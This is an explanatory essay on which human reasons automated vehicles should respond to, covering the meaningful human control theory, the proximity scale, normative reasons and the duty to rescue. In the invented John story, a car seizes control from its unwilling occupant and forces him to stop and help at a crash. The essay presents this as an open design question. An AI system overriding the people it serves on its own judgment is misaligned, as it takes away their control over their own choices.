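# Which Reasons Automated Vehicles Should Respond To: Accident Victims' Interests, Owners' Goals, and Moral and Legal Norms

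## How a vehicle can respond to human reasons

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that carries out the driving task for some or all of a trip. It steers, brakes, monitors the road and determines when to change lanes, so the person in the car may have little or nothing to do. That person usually wants to get somewhere, but how the car moves also matters to pedestrians, other drivers, any company that runs the vehicle, someone lying hurt at the roadside and the legislature that wrote the traffic code. A designer can build the car to respond to some of these people's reasons and ignore others.

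The question of which reasons to build in comes from a theory of "meaningful human control", which philosophers and engineers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands have developed since 2018. In that theory, a vehicle responds to a reason when its behaviour varies with the reason, whether or not the software understands anything. A car that slows down where the speed limit drops is responding to one of the legislature's reasons, whether it gets the limit from a camera or a stored map.

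### Automated and dual-mode vehicles

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a widely used engineering standard, sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Up to Level 2, the human is still the driver and must constantly supervise the assistance features. At Level 3, the system drives, but the human must take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5, the car doesn't depend on anyone taking over. SAE International reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, where the machine performs the entire moment-to-moment driving task.

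A dual-mode vehicle is one that a person can drive by hand and that can also drive itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) reserves the term for fully automated vehicles with a driver's seat, which need no supervision in automated mode. Under the 2022 text, such a vehicle may switch modes only at a standstill. In March 2026 the Commission extended its rules beyond dual-mode vehicles and adapted several definitions. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) uses the term more loosely. Its standard example is a Tesla on Autopilot, a Level 2 system whose driver must keep watching the road and can take back the wheel at speed. That car would not count as dual-mode under European law, but the paper's argument depends on the looser sense, which allows the driver and the automation to conflict while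 the car is moving.

### Responsibility gaps and meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" began in the debate over weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Armed forces commonly answered worries about such weapons by keeping an operator somewhere "in the kill chain". Critics found this too loose because, as *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains, the operator often sees only part of the situation, has very little time, and tends to accept whatever the machine proposes. Someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on causes the outcome without controlling it in any morally relevant sense. Many governments and scholars came to agree that control should be "meaningful", but nobody had a detailed account of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried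 to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, already with self-driving cars in mind as a second application.

Besides safety, their account is motivated by the responsibility gap, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004. We can fairly blame people for a harm only if they could to some extent predict and control what happened. Machines that learn make both difficult, so a harm may occur for which no one is properly to blame. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) illustrates the point with the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian struck in 2018 by an automated car that Uber operated. One could point to the car's designers, its software engineers, the test driver on board, the legislators who let such cars onto public roads, or Uber itself. People who speak of a gap in such cases mean that several parties look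 responsible, but none seems to have had the knowledge and control that responsibility normally requires.

Blame is only part of it. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, distinguish four things that can go missing:

- culpability, or blameworthiness for the harm;
- moral accountability, the capacity to explain to others the behaviour of a system of which one is a part;
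- public accountability, the same capacity in officials who answer to a public forum;
- active responsibility, the capacity to meet one's obligations in the first place.

If a driver has no realistic chance of supervising her car well, she lacks active responsibility even before any crash. Some philosophers doubt that artificial intelligence creates such responsibility gaps, or that the gaps are new. Kozlovski observes that the theory is compatible with either side of this dispute, since its purpose is to establish clear lines of responsibility regardless.

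Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew on the free will literature, particularly the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, to describe the kind of control needed to preserve responsibility. On Fischer and Ravizza's view, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it was responsive to reasons and was the person's own. A process is responsive if, in a broad enough range of circumstances, it would recognise strong reasons to act otherwise and act on them. An agoraphobic fails this test if he sees that he ought to go out into the street to help someone but his phobia keeps him indoors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended both requirements from a single mind to the combination of people, machines and institutions through which people now act, and called the extended requirements tracking and tracing.

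**Tracking** requires that a system be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Getting the right result is therefore not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies almost perfectly by detecting snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. A car that slowed outside schools only because the streets there happened to be narrow would fail in the same way, because its behaviour would depend on the width of the street and not on the reason for slowing. A system that tracks reasons has to both detect the relevant facts, such as a child near the kerb, and vary its behaviour with what people have reason to do about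 them.

The definition requires the reasons to be human but does not specify whose they must be. A system can satisfy it by following the reasons of designers, programmers or legislators, even where it does not follow those of the person operating it. The reasons also need not be good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack is in control of it, and is guilty because of that control. The definition's moral implications therefore depend almost entirely on which reasons count as "relevant". Two people can accept tracking as a condition of control and still disagree about whether a given car meets it, because they disagree about which reasons count. Kozlovski identifies a further ambiguity between motivating reasons (the considerations people actually act on) and normative reasons (the facts that count in favour of acting).

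**Tracing** requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use be in a position to understand both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The usual illustration is the drunk driver. He may be unable to control anything at the moment of the crash, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would drive. With automated systems, knowledge and responsibility can fall to different people. A manufacturer may know the limits of its driving system but pass responsibility to the customer through the terms and conditions. The customer may accept that responsibility but badly overestimate the car, or her own ability to take over in time. The condition then fails because no one person has both the knowledge and the responsibility.

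Both conditions apply to a "system" that includes the driver, the road, the signs and the law as well as the car. A vehicle that cannot deal safely with cyclists might therefore still be under meaningful human control if the road authority gives automated vehicles their own lanes. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also use this broad definition to answer the objection that no foreseeable computer can recognise human reasons and notice when they conflict. They reply that people elsewhere in the system can do this, or designers can do it beforehand and build the result into the vehicle or the road. This reply works well for reasons that designers can foresee, but less well for reasons specific to one situation, which somebody or something has to notice at the time.

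### The proximity scale

Tracking refers to "relevant" reasons but offers no way to list the candidates. In 2019, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio introduced the proximity scale, on which these reasons can be placed. They built it from a model of driving and a tradition in philosophy.

The model of driving comes from John Michon, who in 1985 divided what a driver does into strategic planning (where to go and by what route), tactical manoeuvring (overtaking, choosing a gap in traffic) and operational control (turning the wheel, pressing the brake). Each higher task constrains the ones below it. Technical standards and law have since adopted the scheme. SAE International lists Michon's paper among its references, and the European Commission uses the same three levels. The Commission describes operational functions as taking milliseconds and tactical functions as taking seconds, and it excludes strategic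 functions, such as choosing a destination, from the driving task that the automated system performs.

Read as a theory of control, Michon's model implies that someone controls a vehicle as long as it responds to that person's plans, manoeuvres or operations. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this standard is too weak. A passenger who only names a destination would count as in control, holding what they call "very loose reins" on a process he may not understand. Software could also count as in control, although nobody can hold it responsible. Since the model describes one driver's tasks, it also leaves out everyone else's reasons.

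Philosophers of action study how reasons explain what people do. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1957 that intentions differ in how close they are to action. Some coincide with an action, as when someone opens a door intentionally. Others accompany an action and explain it, as when a burglar enters a flat with the intention of stealing. An intention to see a film tonight may exist before the person has done anything about it. Michael Bratman later explained that the more distant intentions usually belong to larger plans. They resist reconsideration to some extent and lead people to make their other intentions more consistent, which is how people coordinate with their future selves and with each other. Alfred Mele called intentions about the present *proximal* and those about the non-immediate future *distal*. In the 1970s, Joseph Raz argued that rules and norms are also reasons for action, because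 they organise more immediate intentions much as plans do. A speed limit, for example, influences how a whole population uses the accelerator, even though it is nobody's personal plan.

Together, these ideas form a continuous scale from proximal to distal. Michon's operational tasks correspond to proximal intentions and his strategic tasks to distal ones, with the tactical tasks somewhere between. Norms are more distal than anything in Michon's model.

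| Place on the scale | Example in driving | Who typically holds the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most proximal | The intention to steer right or to brake | Driver |
| Less proximal | The intention to leave the motorway | Driver |
| Distal | The plan to get home safely | Driver or passenger |
| Most distal | A traffic law, a duty to help the injured | Government, society |

Whether a reason is proximal or distal depends on its timing and complexity. Proximal reasons are typically closer in time to the manoeuvre, and they are simple. The intention to brake, for example, does not usually break down into anything simpler. A distal reason, such as the plan to go home, breaks down into steps like taking a certain road, which in turn consists of braking, steering right at the crossroads and accelerating again. The plan moves the car only through these smaller steps. Many people have a distal reason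 without ever forming the proximal ones. A taxi passenger wants to arrive by a certain time but has no view about when to brake.

The scale depends only on the order of the reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine a vehicle on Mars that someone on Earth steers away from a crater with a delay of about 14 minutes. The intention to steer is then far from the movement of the wheels, but it is still closer than the plan of the expedition, so the scale is unaffected. One can divide the scale into as many classes as is convenient.

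Their example for cars is a vehicle that steers right on a motorway because the driver intends to take the exit. She intends to take it because she is going home, and she is going home because she wants an early night, so that she will be rested the next day and do well in her profession. Each reason explains the same turn of the wheel, but less directly than the one before. Donald Davidson called this the accordion effect, because one can stretch or squeeze the description of a single action. A car that responded only to the first reason would obey the steering wheel, while one that also responded to the others would have to do something sensible when the steering conflicted with the driver's wish to get home.

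The scale has limits. Time and complexity usually go together, but not always. The rule that one stops at a red light, for example, is old and general but very simple. More importantly, a reason's place on the scale shows its distance from the manoeuvre and does not measure the reason's importance. The urge to overtake a slow lorry and the intention to brake for a child are both proximal. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do sketch a two-rule algorithm under which distal reasons override proximal ones, but they offer it as one possible policy and add that others might give more room to individual freedom.

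### Lucy and John

Two invented stories show the scale at work.

Lucy is driving home on a winter night in dense fog. Her car has an autopilot, but she is a little technophobic and prefers to drive herself. Near a dark alley, the car starts to beep, cuts the engine and swerves gently around a wrecked car that is still smoking. Once past it, Lucy slows down and pulls over in a safe spot to see what has happened.

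John lives near Lucy and is heading home at about the same time, after working very late, with the autopilot on. When he reaches the wreck, his dashboard beeps and the car drives slowly round the site. John knows he has a duty to stop and offer help, but he does not feel like it. Then the car slows sharply and starts to pull over. He grabs the wheel and pushes the accelerator. The dashboard warns him that an emergency procedure is about to begin, and within seconds the steering wheel spins freely and the pedals do nothing. The car pulls off the road with its hazard lights on. A voice orders John to put on his safety vest, get out and offer his help, while the car places an emergency call. With no choice left, and beginning to grasp how serious the situation is, he gets out.

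In Lucy's case, two of her own reasons conflicted. She wanted to steer by hand, but she also planned to get home safely. The car let her steer, but if it had kept following her steering, she would have driven straight into a wreck she could not see. It therefore overrode her steering in favor of her plan. Not letting her drive in fog at all might have been safer still, but on the paper's account that would matter only if someone else's more distal reason required it, such as a regulation against manual driving. Her story also shows that the range of reasons a vehicle responds to is separate from its level of automation. SAE International does not count brief safety interventions as driving automation because they leave the human in the role of driver, so by its standard Lucy was driving an ordinary car when it overrode her.

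John's car overrode both his use of the accelerator, which was a proximal reason, and his plan to go home, which was a distal one. It responded instead to a reason from outside the car. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe this reason both as the victims' interest and as a legal obligation to rescue, which they consider more distal than John's plan. The two coincide in the story, but they need not elsewhere. People can be hurt where the law does not require passers-by to help, and the law can require a stop when someone else is already giving all the help that is needed. A designer would have to know which of the two the car is meant to follow.

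The people in the wreck are *accident victims*, whom a crash has already hurt or stranded and who need help. They differ from *persons at risk*, who are unhurt but whom the vehicle's own driving could harm, such as a pedestrian about to cross. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio touch on persons at risk when they discuss a fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and mention the other road users, who also wanted no collision. Persons at risk need the car to drive carefully, which any acceptable vehicle must do. Accident victims need it to interrupt somebody's journey, and in John's case to make the passenger himself help. Someone could insist on careful driving and still reject the idea that a car should interrupt a journey to help accident victims.

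Mecacci and Santoni de Sio draw a modest conclusion from the stories. They argue that a vehicle under meaningful human control should respond to some distal reasons of its owner or driver, and also to some reasons of other people in society, as moral and legal norms reflect them. The owner and the driver may not be the same person, however. Lucy owns the car she drives, but in a driverless taxi the owner, the passenger and the operator of the service may be three parties with different plans.

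They decline to say which reasons a vehicle should follow. Despite John's story, they are "not necessarily campaigning" for cars that track the interests of accident victims, and they treat the choice as a normative question on which "reasonable persons and policy-makers may disagree". Later work from Delft has kept the question open. Santoni de Sio and colleagues hold that choosing the relevant people and reasons is mostly up to society, and that no one could or should standardise the answer once and for all. Kozlovski still counts making this choice and handling conflicts as a primary challenge for tracking.

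## What it means to respond to a reason

In the tracking condition, the word "reason" covers different kinds of things. When Mecacci and Santoni de Sio discuss John's drive home, they apply it to his intention to press the accelerator, his plan to get home, the victims' interest in rescue and a legal obligation to help. An intention exists in somebody's mind, but an unconscious person still has interests, and a law stays in force even if nobody at the scene has heard of it. A car would need different evidence to detect each of these, so an engineer building one to respond to "human reasons" has to know which ones the phrase means.

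In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that this loose usage is a mistake because intentions, plans, goals, values and norms are, strictly speaking, not reasons. He quotes other writers on the theory who use the word just as broadly. Simeon Calvert and colleagues, in a 2018 paper on truck platoons, count as a reason any factor that can motivate and explain behaviour, and Steven Umbrello's 2020 definition for smart homes includes "objectives, programs and strategies". Kozlovski is more forgiving of the broad usage, and reads "reason" as a placeholder that lets designers attend to values in one application and to preferences in another. That may suit a general theory, but people sometimes intend things that defeat their own goals, and adopt goals they have no good reason to pursue. In those cases a car cannot respond to all of these at once,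 and the placeholder doesn't help designers choose among them.

### Motivating and normative reasons

If a driver turns left, her *motivating reason* is the consideration for which she acted. Whether there was any reason to turn left is a separate question, about *normative reasons*. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes a normative reason as a "consideration that counts in favour of" acting in a particular way.

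Veluwenkamp illustrates the difference between motivating and normative reasons with a woman called Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it is going to rain. Her motivating reason is that belief together with her desire not to get wet. On Donald Davidson's influential account, every motivating reason is a belief and a desire that together cause the action and make sense of it. Normative reasons, on the dominant view, are facts. If the day stays dry, Alida had a motivating reason to bring the umbrella but no normative reason. Conversely, the fact that a man's grandmother is ill gives him a normative reason to visit her in hospital, even if nobody has told him yet. When no one has made a mistake, the fact that counts in favour of the action is also what the person believes and acts on.

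Alida was wrong about the weather, but people can also get the facts right and be wrong about what those facts count in favour of. For example, a driver might correctly notice that the car behind is too close, but wrongly treat that as a reason to brake hard and teach its driver a lesson.

Veluwenkamp argues that both motivating and normative reasons occur at every point on the proximity scale. He is answering a suggestion from one of the writers he discusses, that motivating reasons belong at the near end, with intentions, and normative reasons at the far end, with duties and laws. A driver may steer right because she believes it is the way to the exit, or because she believes it will ultimately help her do well in her profession, and she can be wrong about either.

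| Place on the scale | A motivating reason | A normative reason |
|---|---|---|
| A turn of the wheel | Lucy thinks her lane is clear and wants to keep going | A wreck is blocking the lane |
| A plan | A driver wants to do well at work and thinks an early night will help | She will in fact work better after a good night's sleep |
| A norm | A driver stops at a crash because she fears a fine | The people in the crash need help |

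We could describe Lucy's case as a conflict between her steering and her plan, but the first row suggests we could also say that she had a false belief about the road and her car responded to the fact. Both reasons then concern the same turn of the wheel. This second description makes the engineering easier, because a car can detect a wreck without knowing anything about its driver's plans.

The scale probably leans towards motivating reasons because it draws on Anscombe and Davidson, who wanted to explain why people do what they do. Such explanations depend on what the person thought at the time. Veluwenkamp finds the scale useful and would keep it, but he would have it range over proximal and distal *normative* reasons.

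### The case for tracking normative reasons

Veluwenkamp starts from the accounts of responsibility on which the tracking condition depends, such as Fischer and Ravizza's, which requires the process behind an action to be responsive to reasons. He applies this requirement to a drug addict with irresistible cravings. She has motivating reasons, because she wants the high and believes that the drug will provide it. If responding to motivating reasons were enough, she would be fully in control. Fischer and Ravizza excuse her because she cannot respond to the facts that count in favour of stopping, such as the job and the better life she could have. Someone under hypnosis also acts on beliefs and desires but lacks control. So if meaningful human control is plausible because it draws on accounts like this one, tracking has to concern normative reasons too. Umbrello asked for a smart heating system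 that varies with its user's moral reasoning. Veluwenkamp answers that it should vary with the user's reasons instead, because people can reason badly.

Much in the texts supports him, but some of it does not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from Fischer and Ravizza, but they say a system should respond both to the mental states of human agents and to features of the external world. If a military system reports children at a target and the figures turn out to be young men carrying explosives, the user's beliefs should change, then her reasons, then what the system does. This account includes the facts, but it also gives the user's own outlook a role that a purely normative reading would remove.

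If a controlled system had to do whatever the normative reasons favour, a commander who carries out an unlawful attack would lack control of his weapon simply because the attack was wrong, and he might escape blame for it. Fischer and Ravizza's theory can avoid this problem because it bases responsibility on the capacity to respond to reasons. A thief is responsible because he could have recognised strong reasons to stop and acted on them, even though he did neither. Similarly, a vehicle and the people who run it would need to be *able* to respond to good reasons across a wide enough range of circumstances. This requirement is weaker than always doing what there is most reason to do, and it seems to be the most that the argument from responsibility can establish.

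Some philosophers, including Bernard Williams, hold that a person has a normative reason to do something only if it connects with something she cares about. Veluwenkamp notes that many people find this hard to accept in morality, because it implies that a thorough villain has no reason to reform. Christine Korsgaard and Michael Smith avoid this implication by appealing to the motivations everyone would have under ideal conditions. If they are right, a system should track those ideal motivations, and tracking people's actual motivations would still be a mistake. Only someone who accepts that the villain has no reason to reform can reject that conclusion.

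Kozlovski replied in 2025 with two examples. A car that tracked only normative reasons might not cooperate with its owner's plan to take revenge on a neighbour by driving over his flower bed, which seems sensible. But suppose a gambling addict tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it seems wrong for a car to be the one to stop him.

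One can answer that the gambler's reasons for going to the casino differ from the reasons for driving him there. The fact that an adult has chosen his destination may be a reason to take him there, even if he has chosen badly. The gambler's intention would then matter as evidence of what he has chosen. I think this saves the normative reading but makes it less useful. The owner with the flower bed has also made a choice, and a designer who knows only that the car should track normative reasons does not know which choices deserve deference. Kozlovski points to a proposal by other researchers to set moral boundaries for a vehicle in advance. These could keep the car off lawns except in emergencies and leave the passenger's choice of destination out of what the car evaluates.

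He adds that normative reasons often fail to settle a choice. Joseph Raz gives the example of a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither is better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal. This doesn't count against the claim that tracking concerns normative reasons, but a designer who accepts the claim must still decide how the vehicle should choose in such cases.

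Designing a car to track normative reasons is also difficult in practice, because a car cannot directly detect what counts in favour of what. It has sensors, and a designer or regulator decides how it should respond to their readings. That decision also rests on beliefs, which can be wrong in the same ways as a driver's. Such a car therefore replaces the driver's judgement with someone else's, which is an improvement only where the other person, or the equipment, is in a better position to know. That is plainly so when there is a wreck ahead in dense fog, but the case is much weaker in the casino example.

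### Agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons

In 1970, the philosopher Thomas Nagel introduced a different distinction, between reasons that depend on who the agent is and reasons that do not. Simplified, his scheme states a reason in the following form: for any person *p* and any event *A*, if *A* has the feature *R*, then *p* has a reason to bring *A* about. The reason is *agent-relative* if the description of *R* refers back to *p*, and *agent-neutral* if it does not. (Nagel first called the two "subjective" and "objective". The present names come from Derek Parfit.)

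Suppose someone has a reason to drive to her mother's house. If the reason is that the woman there is *her* mother, it is agent-relative, and a stranger does not share it. If the reason is that the visit would produce a certain amount of happiness, it is agent-neutral, and visiting somebody else would be equally worthwhile if it produced as much happiness. Veluwenkamp says the reason to drive carefully to avoid accidents is also agent-neutral, because anyone in the same circumstances has it.

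Moral theories differ on how many reasons are agent-neutral and how many are agent-relative. Classical utilitarians hold that everyone has a moral reason to do whatever produces the most happiness, which makes all moral reasons agent-neutral. Some deontologists, who hold that certain acts are wrong whatever their consequences, think that a person should not steal even when her theft would prevent several thefts by others. She has an agent-relative reason not to steal herself, which differs from an agent-neutral reason to minimise stealing. Many deontologists still accept that plenty of other reasons are agent-neutral.

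### The incompatibility argument

Veluwenkamp uses this distinction to argue that meaningful human control, as its proponents have defended it, conflicts with a large family of moral theories:

1. The theory of meaningful human control should let us identify who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Tracking plays an important role in identifying them.
3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play that role.
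4. The theory is therefore incompatible with the view that all normative reasons are agent-neutral.

He defends the demand for an identifiable person by returning to the problem that the theory was meant to solve. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires that we can hold someone responsible for the deaths in it, and the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine all seem unsuitable. There may be nobody who is responsible, or there may be somebody whom we cannot find, because too many people worked on the system or because its algorithms are opaque. Suppose a theory counted a weapon as under control whenever it chose the option with the fewest casualties. That admirable standard would not help us identify whom to hold responsible after an unjust killing. The argument still works if a theory of control owes us only a list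 of people whom we could fairly hold responsible, with courts to settle the rest, because even that list has to pick out particular people.

The theory's proponents have written that tracking helps to identify who is in control of a vehicle or responsible for what it does. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that identifying "reasons bearers" helps determine which agents are or could be in control, and to what extent. Calvert and colleagues hold drivers fully responsible to the extent that a vehicle fully responds to their intentions. The idea is attractive because it connects a person to an outcome without requiring a direct causal link, which is useful when nobody was steering.

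This is the weakest premise. John's car responded to the interest of the people in the wreck. If the people whose reasons a car tracks were responsible for what it does, those people would be responsible for stopping John's car, even if they were unconscious at the time, and a child would be responsible for the behaviour of every car that braked for her. So having one's reasons tracked cannot be enough to make one responsible. It could matter at most among people who already play some part in the system's design or use and understand what the system does, and the tracing condition identifies those people.

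The remaining premise is that agent-neutral reasons cannot single anyone out. A danger to pedestrians gives a vehicle's operator, designer and passenger the same reason, so when the car slows down, it responds to the reasons of all three equally. Motivating reasons do not have this problem, because a mental state always belongs to someone. A critic could reply that people who share an aim may still have different tasks. The danger to pedestrians gives the designer a reason to fit better sensors and the driver a reason to watch the road, and one could try to infer their responsibilities from these tasks. But the tasks differ because the two people differ in position, knowledge and abilities, and these again belong to tracing. The premise still holds if one takes it to be about the reasons alone.

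The strict incompatibility holds only if *all* normative reasons are agent-neutral, so anyone who accepts even a few agent-relative reasons avoids it. But on Veluwenkamp's account the reason to avoid accidents is agent-neutral, and so is a large share of the reasons we want a car to respond to. Even people who believe in agent-relative reasons should therefore expect tracking to help little in assigning responsibility for a crash.

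He sees three possible responses for a defender of the theory. One is to deny that all reasons are agent-neutral. The drawback is that this rules out many versions of consequentialism, a view that many philosophers and other people accept in some form. Another is to define tracking in terms of motivating reasons. The theory would then fit any moral view, but its defender could no longer use accounts like Fischer and Ravizza's to support it and would need another justification.

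Veluwenkamp prefers to drop the idea that tracking assigns responsibility. Tracking would then require only that a system respond to the relevant normative reasons and facts, and tracing alone would determine who is responsible for the result. The example of the victims supports this choice, whatever one thinks of agent-neutral reasons. But responsibility then depends entirely on tracing, which fails when knowledge and responsibility fall to different people. Kozlovski does not address the incompatibility argument and still describes tracking as closely connected with responsibility. However, he discusses responsibility gaps under tracing, which comes close to the division Veluwenkamp recommends.

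### Interests, goals and laws

An *interest* is something that makes a person's life go better or worse, whether or not she is thinking about it. A *goal* is something she aims at. A *norm* is a standard of conduct, such as an article of the traffic code or the custom of letting buses pull out. Any of these may accompany a normative reason, but none guarantees that there is one.

An unconscious victim has a strong interest in being rescued. She has no intentions at that moment, so she has no motivating reason for a car to track. She also cannot act, so it makes little sense to ask what she has reason to do. Her interest can affect a car's behaviour only through other people. It may give her a claim on anyone who can help, it may give the driver who comes past a duty to help her, or a legislature may have protected it by law.

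We can tell which of these routes a car follows by what would change its behaviour. A car that responded to the victim's claim would stop at a crash even with nobody inside, for instance to call an ambulance and shield the site. A car that responded to its driver's duty would have no reason to stop when empty, unless the operator had a duty of its own. A car that responded to the law might stop at a crash on one side of a border but drive past an identical one on the other.

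John had a normative reason to stop, but it did not move him. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe his car as putting the victims' interest above his will, and they are right that it went against his will. But if tracking concerns normative reasons, the reason to stop was John's as well as the victims', so the car was also responding to its driver's reason. This does not show that the car should have forced him to stop, because being correct about what someone has reason to do is not enough to justify making him do it.

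An owner's goals can rest on false beliefs. Suppose she sends her car across town to a pharmacy that closed an hour ago. The trip fits her intention and her plan, but the facts don't support it. A car with access to the opening hours could tell her that the pharmacy is closed. The gambler, however, may be right about every fact, so to correct him the car would need a standard for what is worth doing with one's money.

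According to the philosopher Ruth Chang, whose view Kozlovski describes, goals can also create reasons. She holds that when the reasons for two options leave them on a par, as they may for the lawyer and the clarinettist, a person can create a new reason to choose one by committing herself to it. If Chang is right, no car could work out all of its owner's normative reasons from facts about the world outside her, since some would exist only because she had made a commitment.

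Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat traffic norms and road infrastructure as reflecting the intentions of designers, policymakers or society. On that reading, a car that keeps to the speed limit is tracking somebody's intentions. On the normative reading, it tracks a reason only if something counts in favour of that speed, such as children crossing the road, or if the law's authority is itself a reason to obey. If a road crew forgets to remove a low speed limit after roadworks end, a car that detects the sign will still slow down, even though the danger has passed and nobody wants traffic to slow there any more. The car is following a norm, but it is hard to identify anyone's purpose, or any hazard, that it is responding to.

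Mecacci and Santoni de Sio ask which agents' reasons a vehicle should follow. If normative reasons are agent-neutral, the injuries of the people in the wreck count in favour of stopping, whether the agent is John, the company that runs the car, the government or anyone else who could help. A designer who listed those injuries once as the victims' interest, again as the driver's duty and a third time as the purpose of a law might be counting a single consideration three times. She would do better to list the facts, such as that someone is bleeding, that an ambulance is on its way, that the road is icy and that the passenger wants to go home, and then ask how much each of them matters. Her list would still include the people for whom things could go well or badly, but she would no longer need to decide whose reasons these were.

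A car could respond to some reasons only if it knew who was inside. For example, if John has promised his daughter that he will be home before she goes to sleep, he has a reason that the next driver does not have. Accident victims, by contrast, have the same need for help whoever comes along.

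## Accident victims: should the vehicle stop and help?

At the wreck, John's car pulled over against his will, placed an emergency call and told him to get out and help. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not argue that cars ought to behave like this, but someone who thinks they should could reason as follows:

1. A person who comes across someone badly hurt ought to help if helping costs little.
2. Letting a machine do the driving does not cancel that duty.
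3. A vehicle can carry out part of the duty by detecting the crash, stopping and calling for help.
4. Designers should therefore build vehicles that stop at a crash, even when the occupant wants to drive on.

The premises support a vehicle that makes it easier for people to do their duty. But the conclusion applies "even when the occupant wants to drive on", so it also depends on the claim that designers may *make* people do their duty, which someone could reject while accepting every premise.

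### How much a rescuer must give up

The best-known defence of a duty to rescue is Peter Singer's 1972 essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*. Someone walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning. Wading in would muddy his clothes, but he obviously ought to do it. Singer's explanation is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so. A weaker version of this principle requires us to help only if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. John would lose perhaps an hour of sleep by stopping, so both versions imply that he ought to stop.

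Much of the criticism of Singer concerns his extension of the pond case to distant famines, where the need, and so the demand on the giver, never ends. A roadside crash is much more like the pond case. Some philosophers think strangers owe each other only non-interference, but many of them object mainly to *enforcing* a duty of rescue and would still think badly of a man who let a child drown to keep his clothes dry.

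But stopping sometimes puts people at risk. In fog on an unlit road, another car may hit whoever is standing beside the wreck. Robbers can stage a crash. The occupant may be a child travelling alone, or a woman in labour on her way to hospital. The principle survives these cases if the duty to help binds people only when helping involves little risk or sacrifice. That doesn't help a designer much, because the car probably can't detect that its occupant is in labour. A car that applied the principle correctly would need some way for its occupant to say why she can't stop, and John's car has none.

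Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, examines a case in which helping would put the car's occupant at risk, not just delay them. An automated car is standing in traffic just short of a pedestrian crossing, and a distracted driver is approaching from behind at 30 miles per hour. The automated car could detect him and move into the empty lane alongside, but he would then continue towards the crossing, where someone is walking. Even if he started to brake, he would need 40 feet to stop on a dry road. If the automated car stays where it is, it may absorb much of the impact and spare the pedestrian. Its occupant would be in a collision, but a collision is far less dangerous for someone inside a modern car than for someone on foot.

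A duty to rescue can cover the pedestrian even though nobody has hurt her yet, but here helping could injure the car's occupants. Goodall considers the view that the car has a duty to help if the harm to its occupants is "comparable" to the harm facing the pedestrian, but notes that it is unclear what counts as comparable. He suspects that the limit lies somewhat below the pedestrian's own risk. Singer's stronger principle would put it in roughly the same place, while the weaker one would let the car move away as soon as its occupant faced a real injury. The two principles agree about John but not about the pedestrian, so an engineer would have to choose one and express its limit as a number.

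Goodall also asks whether it matters if the car is empty, and whether a car already in the next lane would have to move across and take the impact. If the car is empty, staying put damages only its bodywork, so both versions favour it. It is much harder to demand that a car with a passenger move across, because that puts someone who was in no danger into a collision. How to share out such risks is a question about driving in general, which the duty of rescue cannot settle alone.

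### Whether delegation cancels the duty

John was not driving when he reached the wreck, but Singer's principle depends on what a person is able to do, and someone can be able to stop a car without driving it. The owner of an automated car can normally tell it to pull over, so she still has a duty to help even though she has delegated the steering. John could compare himself to a bus passenger, whom nobody blames when the bus goes past an accident, but bus passengers cannot stop the bus. The most they can do is phone for help, and one of them should if nobody else has called. Whether a robotaxi passenger has a duty to stop depends on whether the operator gives her a way to interrupt the ride.

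Automation does change who notices an accident. A driver has to watch the road, so she normally sees a wreck when she passes one. A passenger doesn't have to, and may be asleep or watching a film. Suppose a motorcyclist is lying beside a country road at three in the morning, and six cars go by in an hour. Today, six drivers would have a chance of seeing him. If all six cars drive themselves, perhaps nobody will notice him, and none of the passengers will be to blame for leaving him there.

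This loss of witnesses is a better reason for building crash detection into cars than the selfishness of people like John, who can drive past a wreck in any car. It also puts more of the duty on companies. A robotaxi operator chooses to put vehicles on the road with nobody watching from inside, but it has cameras on the street and can employ staff to monitor them. It therefore cannot easily excuse itself by saying that a crash went unnoticed.

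### What a vehicle can do at a crash

An automated vehicle cannot bandage a wound or calm a frightened child, but it can detect that something has happened, switch on its lights, report its exact position and send pictures to a dispatcher. It can also stand still, though doing so at the right time is harder than it sounds.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. The California Department of Motor Vehicles described this second movement when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars and reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration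 (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, that its collision-detection software could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed where it was. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty because its early reports on the crash had left out the dragging.

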